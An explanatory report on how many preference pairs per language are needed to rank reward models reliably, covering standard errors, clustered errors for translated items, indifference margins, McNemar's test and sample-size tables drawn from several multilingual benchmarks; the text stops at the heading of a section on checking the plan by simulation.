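# How Much Evidence per Language Is Needed to Rank Reward Models Reliably

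## What a per-language reward model score measures

A reward model is a machine-learning system that rates how well an answer responds to a prompt. Developers of chatbots and other large language models rely on reward models because training needs far more ratings than people can supply. Researchers test a reward model by giving it pairs of answers, one known to be better, and counting how often it rates the better one higher. Most of these tests are in English, but since 2024 several research groups have published multilingual tests. They report a percentage for each reward model in each language, usually without error bars. People use these percentages to conclude that one model is the best choice for Arabic, or that another is weaker in Hebrew than in Spanish. The reliability of such conclusions depends on what the percentage counts and how many answer pairs it is based on.

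### How a reward model works

A language model first learns to predict text and then to follow instructions. After that, it usually goes through preference learning, in which developers train it toward answers that people like. They use preference pairs, each consisting of one prompt and two answers, with the better answer labelled "chosen" and the worse "rejected". *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to build a judge of answers from such pairs.

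The classic method is to train a separate scoring model. Developers take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and fit it to the pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If s₁ is the score of the chosen answer and s₂ the score of the rejected one, then

P(chosen preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)))

Training raises this probability over the pairs in the training data. The formula uses only the difference s₁ − s₂, so adding 10 to every score does not change the probability. Training therefore determines how answers to the same prompt compare, but not the general level of the scores.

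Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate scoring model. The tuned model can then also serve as a reward model. An answer scores highly if its probability is much higher under the tuned model than under the untuned one.

Developers can also ask an existing language model which answer is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the training method of that name, reprints a widely copied prompt that instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, weigh helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore the order and length of the answers, and end with a code letter for the first answer, the second or a tie. Gureja and colleagues use a version that names the language of the question and the language the answers should be in, and omits the option of a tie. They call all of these systems reward models, including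 prompted judges.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to favor answers that scored well. If the reward model misjudges Vietnamese answers, the language model learns from those mistakes, and its own Vietnamese answers reflect them. Reward models are also used after training, in best-of-N sampling and filtering. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes several answers, such as 32, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. In filtering, an operator blocks every answer that scores below a cut-off, for instance to keep harmful text from reaching users. Best-of-N sampling only requires the reward model to rank answers to the same prompt correctly, while filtering requires scores to be comparable across prompts and languages.

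### From answer pairs to a percentage

A reward model that outputs scores rates the two answers in each pair separately. Its pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score, and guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

Scoring a prompted judge involves more choices, because the judge sees both answers at once and replies in words. Some judges favour whichever answer comes first, so Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, ran each pair in both orders and averaged the two accuracies. For one small open model, InternVL-3.5-2B, accuracy on their general image-and-text questions differed by 56 percentage points between the two orders. Some judges also fail to give a verdict in the requested format. *Lost in Translation* and *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) both count an unreadable verdict as wrong, and in *PRIMEAPE* the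 worst of twelve judges gave a readable verdict only 63% of the time. A prompted judge's accuracy therefore partly measures whether it follows instructions, and can fall below 50% even when its readable verdicts are better than chance.

A reward model can have high pairwise accuracy in two languages and still cause a filter to accept more answers in one than in the other. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) scored the same translated answers in 23 languages, including English, and applied one cut-off to all of them. The reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B ranked 93% of safety pairs correctly in English and 87% in Ukrainian, yet 23% of the English answers passed the cut-off, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One test question asked why free speech leads to hate speech, and the rejected answer accepted that premise. The model ranked the pair correctly in both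 languages, but the rejected answer scored −4.51 in English, where the filter blocked it, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, where it passed. Adding eight points to every Ukrainian score would not change pairwise accuracy in Ukrainian, because the order within each pair would stay the same. Pairwise accuracy measures ordering within one language, so anyone deploying a filter has to measure acceptance rates as well.

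### How precisely a test pins the percentage down

The pairs in a test are a sample from all the questions and answers a reward model might meet in a language, and another sample of the same size would give a somewhat different percentage. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy that an unlimited supply of similar pairs would give. For an accuracy a, measured on n independent pairs, it is

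standard error = √(a(1 − a) / n)

If a reward model gets 80 of 100 pairs right, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, which gives about 80% ± 8 points, or 72% to 88%. Intervals built this way contain the true accuracy in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test. M-RewardBench has 2,869 pairs in each language, and with that many, the same 80% accuracy has a standard error of 0.75 points and an interval of ±1.5 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many pairs because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs.

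Suppose a developer wants to know whether this model's true accuracy is above 75%. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if the true accuracy were only 75%. For 80 right answers out of 100, it is 0.15, or about one in seven. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which in this case takes at least 83 right answers.

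Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists. A model whose true accuracy is 80% gets 83 or more out of 100 right only 27% of the time, so a test with 100 pairs would usually miss its advantage over 75%. A test with 2,869 pairs would almost always detect it. Researchers usually plan for a power of at least 80%. A result of "no significant difference" from an underpowered test is weak evidence that two accuracies are equal, because the test would probably have given that result even if they differed.

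### Where the test items come from

Gureja and colleagues built a multilingual benchmark by using Google Translate on RewardBench, an English set of 2,985 preference pairs. People then checked the translations and removed items that make no sense outside English, such as requests for words that rhyme with "moon", along with some coding tasks. This left 296 chat pairs, 407 harder chat pairs ("chat-hard"), 736 safety pairs and 1,430 reasoning pairs in each language. The pairs are the same in every language, so a score gap between two languages cannot come from a harder selection of questions in one of them, though it can still come from the translation.

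Gureja and colleagues count 23 languages besides English because they count Chinese twice, once for each script, but their tables have 22 columns. Other papers reach 23 by adding English to the 22. German and Chinese also have 400 pairs each that test whether a reward model can pick the better of two translations, and these are not included in the 2,869.

The precision of a language's score depends on how the sections are weighted. Reasoning makes up half of all pairs, so it determines half of the score if every pair counts equally. If the four sections count equally, one chat pair counts almost five times as much as one reasoning pair, and the interval around a score of 80% widens from ±1.5 to ±1.7 points. Gureja and colleagues report a weighted average of the section scores, so recomputing their intervals requires knowing which weights they used.

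M-RewardBench remains in use for newer models. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, used it to check its reward models. *mR3* (2025), which trained multilingual reward models, compared them on M-RewardBench, MM-Eval, and *IndoPref* (2025), a set of Indonesian preferences from native speakers. Laskar and colleagues extended the translation approach to questions about images and charts. Their MM-JudgeBench covers 25 languages, including English, and uses Gemini-3-Pro for translation. GPT-5 produced the labels in its chart half, so accuracy there means agreement with GPT-5.

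Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *MM-Eval*, argue against translating whole benchmarks, on the grounds that translation leaves artefacts and skips problems that only arise in multilingual use. They assembled 4,981 pairs from five separate sources:

- For reasoning, a language model wrote 32 solutions to each maths problem in the language of the problem, and the builders took one right and one wrong.
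- The chat pairs are real conversations that volunteers had ranked.
- Linguistics pairs ask about rhymes, alphabetical order and words that sound alike.
- "Language hallucination" pairs set a clean answer against one with words from another language mixed in.
- The safety pairs put a refusal next to a harmful reply. These do use machine translation, for the prompts and the harmful replies.

No language has all five categories. The 914 safety pairs cover ten languages, with 89 to 93 in each, and the 444 chat pairs cover seven, from 40 in Catalan to 97 in English. French has only reasoning and chat, while Arabic has only language hallucination and safety, so we can learn very little about the two languages by comparing their total scores. Even within reasoning, the items may not be equally difficult across languages, since Son and colleagues suspect that the wrong solutions a model writes in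 a low-resource language are easier to spot.

MM-Eval has a separate subset with 50 parallel items in each of 122 languages. In each item, the chosen answer is a coherent reading-comprehension exercise, and the rejected answer combines a passage, question and options from different exercises. Son and colleagues made this subset easy on purpose. They use it to check whether the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers stays the same size across languages, rather than to compute accuracy.

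*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, which tests reward models in ten languages on safety and on knowledge of customs, values and idioms. Each item has one right answer among four, so guessing gives 25%, and a score of 70% is not comparable to 70% on pairs, where guessing gives 50%. The safety part has 200 items per language.

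Human preferences collected separately in each language are the most direct evidence, and the scarcest. Mikhailov and colleagues translated 20 prompts by hand into six languages, had five models answer each one, and paired the answers in every possible way. That gives ten pairs per prompt and up to 200 per language. These pairs are not independent, because they share 20 prompts and 100 answers. A judge that misreads one Yoruba prompt can get all ten of its pairs wrong, so the simple standard error formula, which assumes independence, will give too small a value. Ties further reduce the number of usable pairs. Annotators called 33.5% of the Urdu pairs and 2% of the Hindi pairs ties on overall quality, which leaves 133 and 196 pairs with a winner. On safety, they called 94.6% of all comparisons ties, so only about 120 pairs across all seven languages show a preference.

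Other sets of this kind are similar in size. *SeaExam and SeaBench* (2025) had native-speaking linguists judge 300 pairs of answers, drawn from 100 questions, in each of three Southeast Asian languages. *MENLO* (2025), which tests how native an answer sounds, has 6,423 pairs across 47 language varieties, or about 137 each, according to Mikhailov and colleagues' inventory of benchmarks. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses a medical-advice set with 270 questions each in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam.

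The last column below gives the 95% interval around a score of 80%, assuming all items are independent. For sets with several pairs per prompt, the real uncertainty is at least this large.

| Test set | Source | Languages | Items per language | Interval at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-RewardBench, all | Gureja and colleagues | 22, Chinese in two scripts | 2,869 | ±1.5 |
| – reasoning | | same | 1,430 | ±2.1 |
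| – safety | | same | 736 | ±2.9 |
| – chat-hard | | same | 407 | ±3.9 |
| – chat | | same | 296 | ±4.6 |
| MM-JudgeBench, general | Laskar and colleagues | 25 | about 1,240 | ±2.2 |
| MM-JudgeBench, charts | | 25 | about 1,200 | ±2.3 |
| CARB, all | Zhang and colleagues | 10 | 800 or 992 | ±2.8 or ±2.5 |
| – safety | | 10 | 200 | ±5.5 |
| MM-Eval, five main parts | Son and colleagues | 18 | 164 to 511 | ±6.1 to ±3.5 |
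| – safety | | 10 | 89 to 93 | ±8 |
| – chat | | 7 | 40 to 97 | ±12 to ±8 |
| – consistency | | 122 | 50 | ±11 |
| SeaBench | *SeaExam and SeaBench* | 3 | 300 | ±4.5 |
| PRIMEAPE, outside English | Mikhailov and colleagues | 6 | 86 to 200 | ±8.5 to ±5.5 |
| MENLO | *MENLO* | 47 varieties | about 137 | ±6.7 |

The largest set is not necessarily the most useful. Son and colleagues had five reward models each pick the best of 32 answers to competition maths problems in several languages. The models' MM-Eval scores tracked how well they picked (p = 0.03), while their M-RewardBench scores did not. Zhang and colleagues trained language models with 17 different reward models and found that CARB scores tracked the results on cultural tasks, while M-RewardBench scores did not. Five models are few for estimating a correlation, and each team checked its benchmark on tasks similar to the benchmark's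 own items. Still, two independent teams found that M-RewardBench predicted results in use poorly. Both comparisons used overall scores, so they don't show whether a reward model's Korean score predicts how well it will do in Korean.

### Which languages the tests cover

A low-resource language has little text and few tools for training and testing models. A common measure is the scale Pratik Joshi and colleagues published in 2020, which runs from class 0, with almost no data, to class 5, with the most. Gureja and colleagues list four M-RewardBench languages in class 5 (French, German, Japanese and Spanish), eleven in class 4 and six in class 3 (Arabic, Greek, Hebrew, Indonesian, Romanian and Ukrainian). They list Chinese as "4,0", apparently one figure for each script, but a 0 for one script hardly makes Chinese a low-resource language. A study that finds reward models do worse on M-RewardBench's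 "lower-resource" languages is therefore comparing the top of the scale with the middle. CARB's ten languages also fall in classes 3 to 5.

Son and colleagues use a different measure, a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They call a language high-resource if its share is above 1%, medium-resource if it is above 0.1%, and low-resource if it is below that. Arabic is medium-resource on this scale, but Gureja and colleagues list it as high-resource and class 3, so a claim about "low-resource languages" means little unless its author names the scale.

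MM-Eval's main parts include four languages that are low-resource by the Common Crawl measure. Swahili has 308 pairs (215 maths, 93 safety), Basque 259 (166 language hallucination, 93 safety), Telugu 222 (all maths) and Galician 164 (75 linguistics, 89 safety). None of the four has any chat pairs, although most users of language models use them for chat. Laskar and colleagues added Kazakh because they judged that none of the M-RewardBench languages was low-resource. PRIMEAPE adds Yoruba, with 200 pairs from 20 prompts. Most of the other low-resource languages among MM-Eval's 122 have only the 50 easy consistency items.

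For languages with fewer resources, researchers have had to make their own test data. *Relic* (2025), a study of reward models for Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, names the scarcity of good preference data as a key obstacle to evaluating these models. The study translated three English preference sets into the four languages and corrected the translations by hand.

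## Stating the claim before choosing the number of items

The number of preference pairs a team needs to translate and correct by hand for Bodo or Odia depends on what the team wants to claim. Two hundred Odia pairs are usually enough to show that one reward model beats another by 15 points in Odia, but no number of them can show that it is better in most Indian languages.

### Five claims that need different evidence

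Let a(A, L) be the true pairwise accuracy of reward model A in language L, meaning its accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pairs. Readers draw at least five kinds of conclusion from a multilingual results table, and each concerns a different quantity.

| Claim | Quantity to estimate | What is sampled | What is held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B in language L | a(A, L) − a(B, L) | items in L | the language, both models |
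| A is worse in L than in English | a(A, English) − a(A, L) | items, ideally the same ones in both languages | both languages, the model |
| The order of M models in L | the ranks of a(1, L) to a(M, L) | items in L | the language, the list of models |
| A beats B in most languages | the share of languages where a(A, L) > a(B, L) | items, and also languages if "most" includes untested ones | both models |
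| A will hold its rank in an untested language | the rank of a(A, L) for a new L | languages, and items within each | the list of models |

A comparison of two models in one language depends only on pairs in that language. In Gureja and colleagues' results, Gemma 2 9B scores 75.0% in Hebrew and URM Llama 3.1 8B scores 64.0%. Measuring that gap more precisely would take more Hebrew pairs, and adding Greek pairs would not help. If the model is a prompted judge, the result also holds only for the wording of the instructions it was given.

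A comparison with English works best on parallel items. The English RewardBench has 116 more pairs than M-RewardBench, so a like-for-like comparison excludes those pairs from the English score. The mix of tasks also matters, because the drop from English can vary by task. Averaged over languages, URM Llama 3.1 8B scores 20.8 points lower than in English on chat but only 3.4 points lower on safety.

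Ranking ten models in one language involves 45 pairwise comparisons, and the hardest are between models with similar scores. In Arabic, the models in third, fourth and fifth place score 76.7%, 76.4% and 75.8%. A test just large enough to detect the 11-point gap in Hebrew would be too small to rank these three reliably.

"Better in most languages" is easy to confuse with "better on average". Gemma 2 9B averages 76.6% on M-RewardBench and URM Llama 3.1 8B averages 76.2%, yet each is ahead in 11 of the 22 languages. Without Hebrew, URM's average would be 0.1 points higher than Gemma's.

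All five claims are about models whose weights are already fixed. A developer who wants to know whether a training recipe is better also has to sample training runs. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions and compared their scores on RewardBench. The gap in reward between the chosen and rejected answers varied considerably from run to run on chat pairs (a mean variance of 2.37, for rewards on a scale of 1 to 20) but hardly at all on reasoning pairs (0.09). *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language-model training, repeated a recipe with new random seeds and found roughly twice as much variance as the usual error bar covers. Adding test items does not reduce that variance, so one run of each recipe is weak evidence about which recipe is better.

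### The same difference with different units

The standard error of an average difference depends on what counts as one observation. If d̄ is the average difference between two models over n units, and s is the standard deviation of the difference from unit to unit, the test statistic is

t = d̄ / (s / √n)

In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) changed only the unit. They used results for 15 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Each model had answered every question under 100 prompt wordings, so drawing 100 questions per subject gave 570,000 observations per model.

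When Neuhof and Benjamini treated every observation as a separate unit, each model had a single rank. They then averaged each model's results within a subject and used the 57 subjects as units. The average differences between models stayed the same, but the rank intervals now overlapped, and three models could each have ranked fourth. With the 100 prompt wordings as units, the intervals were narrow again, even with only 57 of the wordings. The overlap therefore arose because the models' relative strengths vary more from subject to subject than from wording to wording, not because there were fewer units.

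The analysis by single observations supports a claim about this set of questions, subjects and wordings. Predicting which model will do better on other subjects requires the analysis by subject.

Languages in a multilingual benchmark are like subjects in an experiment. On M-RewardBench, Aya Expanse 32B averages 1.4 points more than BTRM Qwen 2 7B. Treating all 63,118 results per model (2,869 pairs in 22 languages) as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 1.9 points, which looks conclusive. Treating the 22 languages as the independent units gives an interval of −0.1 to 2.9, which includes zero. Aya leads by more than nine points in Greek and Hindi but trails in seven languages, including Spanish, Korean and Portuguese, so a different selection of languages could easily have reversed the order.

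Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, found the same pattern in other multilingual tasks. They split the variation in a model's scores into differences between languages, differences between test sets in one language, and randomness in the model's training or answers. For four language models on a question-answering test, the standard deviation of scores was 5 to 12 points between languages and about 0.7 to 1.5 points from the other two sources combined.

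They also compared models that find names in text, using 61 datasets in 51 languages. One model led another by 12.2 points, or 42 standard errors, when the datasets were fixed. When they drew ten of the datasets at random each time, the lead fell to 3.6 standard errors. Using fewer datasets would alone reduce it only to about 17, so most of the drop comes from how much the lead varies between datasets. A smaller lead of 2.0 points fell from 4.0 standard errors to 1.4, below the usual threshold of about two.

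However, languages can differ greatly in difficulty without making model comparisons uncertain. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages and found that the models largely agreed on which languages were hard. A language that is equally hard for A and B lowers both scores and leaves the gap between them unchanged. The interval for "A beats B" widens only when the gap varies from language to language, as it does between Aya and BTRM.

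Predicting a rank in an untested language is the most demanding of the five claims. To support it, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, construct a prediction interval that should contain a model's rank on a new task. They estimate the model's range of plausible ranks on each tested task, sort the upper and lower limits of these ranges, and trim the extremes. More items make the ranks on tested tasks more certain, but the prediction interval stays wide if the model's true rank varies across tasks.

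The number of languages also limits which ranks can be ruled out. With 22 languages, there are too few extreme values to trim at the 95% level, so every model's interval runs from first place to last, however many pairs each language has. This method needs at least 39 languages to rule out any rank with 95% confidence. Neuhof and Benjamini settled for a 45% guarantee on MMLU with 47 subjects. Methods that assume a particular distribution of scores can work with fewer languages, but their results depend on that assumption.

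Even Neuhof and Benjamini's method assumes that the new task comes from the same population as the tested ones. That assumption is hard to defend for a language such as Yoruba when nearly all the tested languages are in classes 3 to 5 of the Joshi scale. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that average scores rose from 42% in class 1 to 70% in class 5. Features such as script, language family and distance from English accounted for 79% of the variation between languages on knowledge tasks and 92% on reasoning tasks. These features may help predict how accurate a model will be in a new language, but they do not show which of two models will be more accurate.

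### Translated pairs are not independent

M-RewardBench has 66,787 instances: 23 language versions of the same 2,869 pairs, plus 800 translation pairs. If a reward model scores the wrong solution to a maths problem above the right one in French, it will probably do the same in Italian, so the Italian result adds less information than a new problem would.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for such data. A cluster is a group of related items, here all the language versions of one pair. Let s be 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one, s̄ the average over all n results, and SE the ordinary standard error. For results i and j in cluster c,

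clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

The sum runs over every pair of results in the same cluster. Each term is positive when the model gets both right or both wrong, so agreement within clusters raises the standard error. If the results in a cluster always agree, each cluster counts as one observation. If they are unrelated, the sum is close to zero and the ordinary standard error is correct. To compare two models, Miller applies the same calculation to the difference between their scores on each item.

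Miller's multilingual example is MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems in ten languages, which makes 2,500 questions in 250 clusters. For an Anthropic model, the clustered standard error was 1.62 points, 1.88 times the ordinary one of 0.86. The 2,500 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. The ratio varies by test. Miller found 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with fewer questions per passage.

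The design effect, a formula from survey research, gives a quick estimate when the individual results are unavailable. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, states it as

design effect = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

where n̄ is the average cluster size and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent items. Miller's MGSM ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28. If M-RewardBench had the same correlation, its 65,987 translated instances would be worth about 9,200 independent pairs. The interval around an average accuracy of 80% would be ±0.8 points instead of ±0.3.

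This correction applies to averages over languages. Within one language, each translated pair occurs only once, so the interval of ±1.5 points for 2,869 pairs needs no adjustment for translation. Other kinds of clusters can still matter within a language. For example, PRIMEAPE's 200 Yoruba pairs are clustered by the 20 prompts they come from.

Whether languages should also count as clusters depends on the claim. Writing about economic data in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that the data alone cannot settle the question, and that researchers need to ask whether the population they care about contains clusters missing from the sample. In one simulation, they drew people at random from all 100 clusters in a population. The clustered standard error was 25 times the ordinary one, but the ordinary one was right because no cluster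 was missing. Similarly, a company that will use a reward model only in the 22 languages of M-RewardBench can treat the languages as fixed and cluster by pair, but a researcher making a claim about languages in general has to allow for the languages left out.

Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50 clusters, and reports that with 11 to 20, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. M-RewardBench has enough pairs to cluster by pair, but too few languages to cluster by language without a small-sample correction.

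For more than two models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits one statistical model to all the results, with effects for each language model, each cluster, and each item within a cluster. The item effect is easy to forget, but in a test on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions grouped by subject, leaving it out raised the standard error of a difference between two models from 1.30 to 1.57 points, because the calculation no longer used the fact that all models had answered the same questions. Software can also wrongly estimate the cluster effect as zero when results are only right or wrong and the clustering is weak. This happened in an early version of the study, so the estimate is worth checking against Miller's formula.

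### The smallest difference worth acting on

With enough items, almost any difference becomes statistically significant, including ones too small to matter. Researchers therefore need to set the smallest difference that would change a decision before they choose the number of items. Neuhof and Benjamini call this an indifference margin, and test whether one model is better than another by more than the margin. When they set it at 2 points on MMLU, the rank intervals overlapped even with single observations as units. By the same standard, Aya's 1.4-point average lead over BTRM would be too small to matter, even if it were confirmed on an unlimited number of pairs.

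There is no good reason to use a difference of 2 percentage points in accuracy everywhere. Raising accuracy from 80% to 82% removes a tenth of a reward model's errors, while raising it from 95% to 97% removes two fifths. How much those errors matter depends on how the reward model is used.

The link between benchmark accuracy and results in use is clearest for best-of-N sampling. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that scores on *RewardBench 2*, their harder English successor to RewardBench, correlated strongly with best-of-N results. A developer can use such a relationship to set the margin, the smallest difference in accuracy worth acting on. Suppose trials in Vietnamese show that a reward model with 10 points more accuracy yields four more acceptable answers per hundred, and the developer would switch models for one more. The margin is then 2.5 points. The trials have to be in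 the language concerned, because a relationship found in English may not hold in other languages.

Accuracy is a weaker guide for reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling but can do worse in training than a less accurate one. Malik and colleagues found that training results could drop significantly when the reward model and the language model came from different model families. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a set of reasoning models, reports that higher RewardBench scores did not always lead to better chat performance after training, and suggests that gains above about 90% may hardly matter. A developer choosing a reward model for training may learn more from a short training run with each candidate than from thousands of extra test pairs.

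If two reward models cost the same and a developer has to pick one today, the one with the higher score is the better choice, even if the difference is not significant. A margin matters more when switching is expensive, or when someone wants to publish the claim that one model is better. Safety decisions often need a non-inferiority margin instead, which limits how much worse a model may be.

Researchers should fix the margin before they see the results. Otherwise they can choose one just below the difference they found. If the margin is based on the scores themselves, Neuhof and Benjamini recommend either setting it on one part of the data and running the test on another, or dividing the permitted error rate between the two steps. Choosing a smaller margin than the decision requires adds a lot of work, because halving the margin quadruples the number of pairs that native speakers must write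 or correct.

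## Calculating the items needed for one comparison

Once a team has chosen the smallest difference worth acting on, it can calculate how many preference pairs it needs to detect that difference. To compare two reward models in one language, the team needs only one other number, the discordance rate, which is the share of pairs that exactly one of the two models gets right.

### Counting the disagreements

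When models A and B score the same preference pairs, each pair has one of four outcomes.

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A correct** | both correct | only A correct (share p₁₀) |
| **A wrong** | only B correct (share p₀₁) | both wrong |

Pairs that both models get right, or both get wrong, do not affect the difference in their accuracy, δ = p₁₀ − p₀₁. The discordance rate is ψ = p₁₀ + p₀₁.

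To find the standard error, give each pair a value D: +1 if only A is correct, −1 if only B is correct, and 0 otherwise. The average of D is δ. Since D² is 1 for every disagreement and 0 for every other pair, its average is ψ. The variance of D is the average of D² minus the square of the average of D, which is ψ − δ². For n independent pairs, therefore,

standard error of the difference = √(ψ − δ²) / √n

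Suppose two models, A and B, score the 736 safety pairs of M-RewardBench in one language and disagree on 110 of them (15%). A is right on 65 of these and B on 45. A's accuracy is 2.7 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 1.4 points and a 95% interval from −0.1 to 5.5.

A reader who knows only the two accuracies, say 81.4% and 78.7%, has to treat the scores as independent and add their variances. This gives a standard error of 2.1 points and an interval from −1.4 to 6.8 for the difference. Matching the precision of the paired analysis this way would take more than twice as many pairs. Multilingual results tables usually contain only accuracies, so their readers can calculate only the wider interval. Miller recommends publishing the paired difference and its standard error for each comparison, along with the correlation between the two models' scores.

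McNemar's test is the standard significance test for paired results of this kind. It uses only the disagreements. If A and B were equally accurate, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, with A right half the time. Let n₁₀ be the number of pairs that only A gets right and n₀₁ the number that only B gets right. The test statistic is

χ² = (n₁₀ − n₀₁)² / (n₁₀ + n₀₁)

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if χ² exceeds 3.84. A split of 65 to 45 gives 3.64 (p = 0.056), just short of significance. A split of 66 to 44 gives 4.40 (p = 0.036).

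An exact version of the test calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly. When there are few disagreements, the two versions can lead to different conclusions. On 91 pairs with 14 disagreements, a split of 11 to 3 gives p = 0.03 by the formula and 0.06 by the exact test. A team should therefore choose the version before it sees the results.

### From a difference to a number of pairs

A measured difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured one would fall below that threshold half the time, so power would be only 50%. To reach 80%, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. For small differences, δ² is negligible next to ψ (0.0004 against 0.15 when δ is 2 points), so the standard error is close to √(ψ/n). Setting δ equal to 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors and solving for n gives

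n ≈ (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × ψ / δ²

Here α is the accepted false positive rate, 1 − β is the power, and each z is the corresponding point on the normal curve. With α = 0.05 and 80% power, the squared sum of the z values is 7.85. With 90% power it is 10.5, so the comparison needs about a third more pairs.

| True difference | Pairs at ψ = 0.10 | Pairs at ψ = 0.15 | Pairs at ψ = 0.20 | Pairs at ψ = 0.30 |
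|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,800 | 11,800 | 15,700 | 23,500 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 2,900 | 3,900 | 5,900 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,300 | 1,700 | 2,600 |
| 5 points | 310 | 470 | 630 | 940 |

URM Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B rank third and fourth in Arabic on M-RewardBench, 0.3 points apart. If that were the true difference and ψ were 0.15, confirming it would take about 131,000 Arabic pairs. Another criterion, such as cost, would be a better basis for choosing between them for Arabic.

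Most teams have a test set of fixed size and want to know what it can detect. Solving the same formula for δ gives the minimum detectable difference:

δ ≈ 2.80 × √(ψ/n)

| Test set, per language | Pairs | ψ = 0.10 | ψ = 0.15 | ψ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-RewardBench, all | 2,869 | 1.7 points | 2.0 points | 2.9 points |
| – reasoning | 1,430 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| – safety | 736 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
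| – chat-hard | 407 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 7.6 |
| – chat | 296 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| CARB, safety | 200 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 10.8 |
| MM-Eval, safety | about 91 | 9.3 | 11.4 | 16.1 |

The formula also applies to CARB, whose items have four answers instead of two, because each result is still right or wrong. All these figures are for a single planned comparison, and testing many models or languages at once takes more items.

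### Finding the discordance rate

Two models' accuracies alone are not enough to estimate ψ well. If both are 80% accurate, ψ could be anything from 0, when they make exactly the same errors, to 40%, when they never err on the same pair. If their errors were unrelated, it would be 32%. Gureja and colleagues report each model's accuracy in each language, but not how often two models disagree.

Older results can provide a first guess. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, compared the predictions of ten language models on GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests. They found that two numbers predicted the agreement between models very well (R² = 0.97):

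agreement ≈ 0.41 + 0.58 × (accuracy of the weaker model) − 0.47 × (difference in accuracy)

This formula gives a ψ of about 0.15 for models at 77% and 79% accuracy, and about 0.07 for models at 90% and 92%. However, the ten models were mostly more accurate than today's reward models are on M-RewardBench, and they were more similar to each other than a trained scorer is to a prompted judge. A ψ of 0.15 is therefore a reasonable starting assumption for two similar reward models, but it is probably too low for two very different ones.

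Item-level results from reward models themselves are better evidence. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) released the scores that each model gave to each answer in the English benchmark, so anyone can count the disagreements between two of those models. The English figure may still be too low for other languages, because a model that makes more errors in Telugu than in English has more chances to disagree with the other model.

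The best estimate comes from a pilot in the language itself, and this pilot does not need human labels. Each preference pair has only two answers, so exactly one model is correct whenever the two models prefer different answers. A team can collect a few hundred Telugu prompts with two answers each, run both reward models, and count how often they disagree. (Unreadable verdicts from a prompted judge need separate treatment.)

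McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which the two models disagree, so annotators in the main study need to label only those. At ψ = 0.15, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 2,900 pairs, of which only about 440 need human labels. Those labels are enough only for that comparison, because a third model would disagree with the first two on other pairs.

A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of ψ. If two models disagree on 15 of 100 pairs, the 95% interval for ψ runs from 9% to 23%, and the number of pairs needed to detect a 2-point difference ranges from about 1,800 to 4,600. Planning with a value near the top of the interval is safer. With 500 pilot pairs and the same disagreement rate, the interval narrows to between 12% and 18%.

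Agreement rates carry over well between samples of the same kind. Card and colleagues compared 144 models on the validation and test parts of SQuAD 2.0, an English question-answering benchmark, and found a correlation of 0.99 between the agreement rates in the two parts. But a pilot on maths problems would be a poor guide to how often models disagree on safety.

### Checking the plan by simulation

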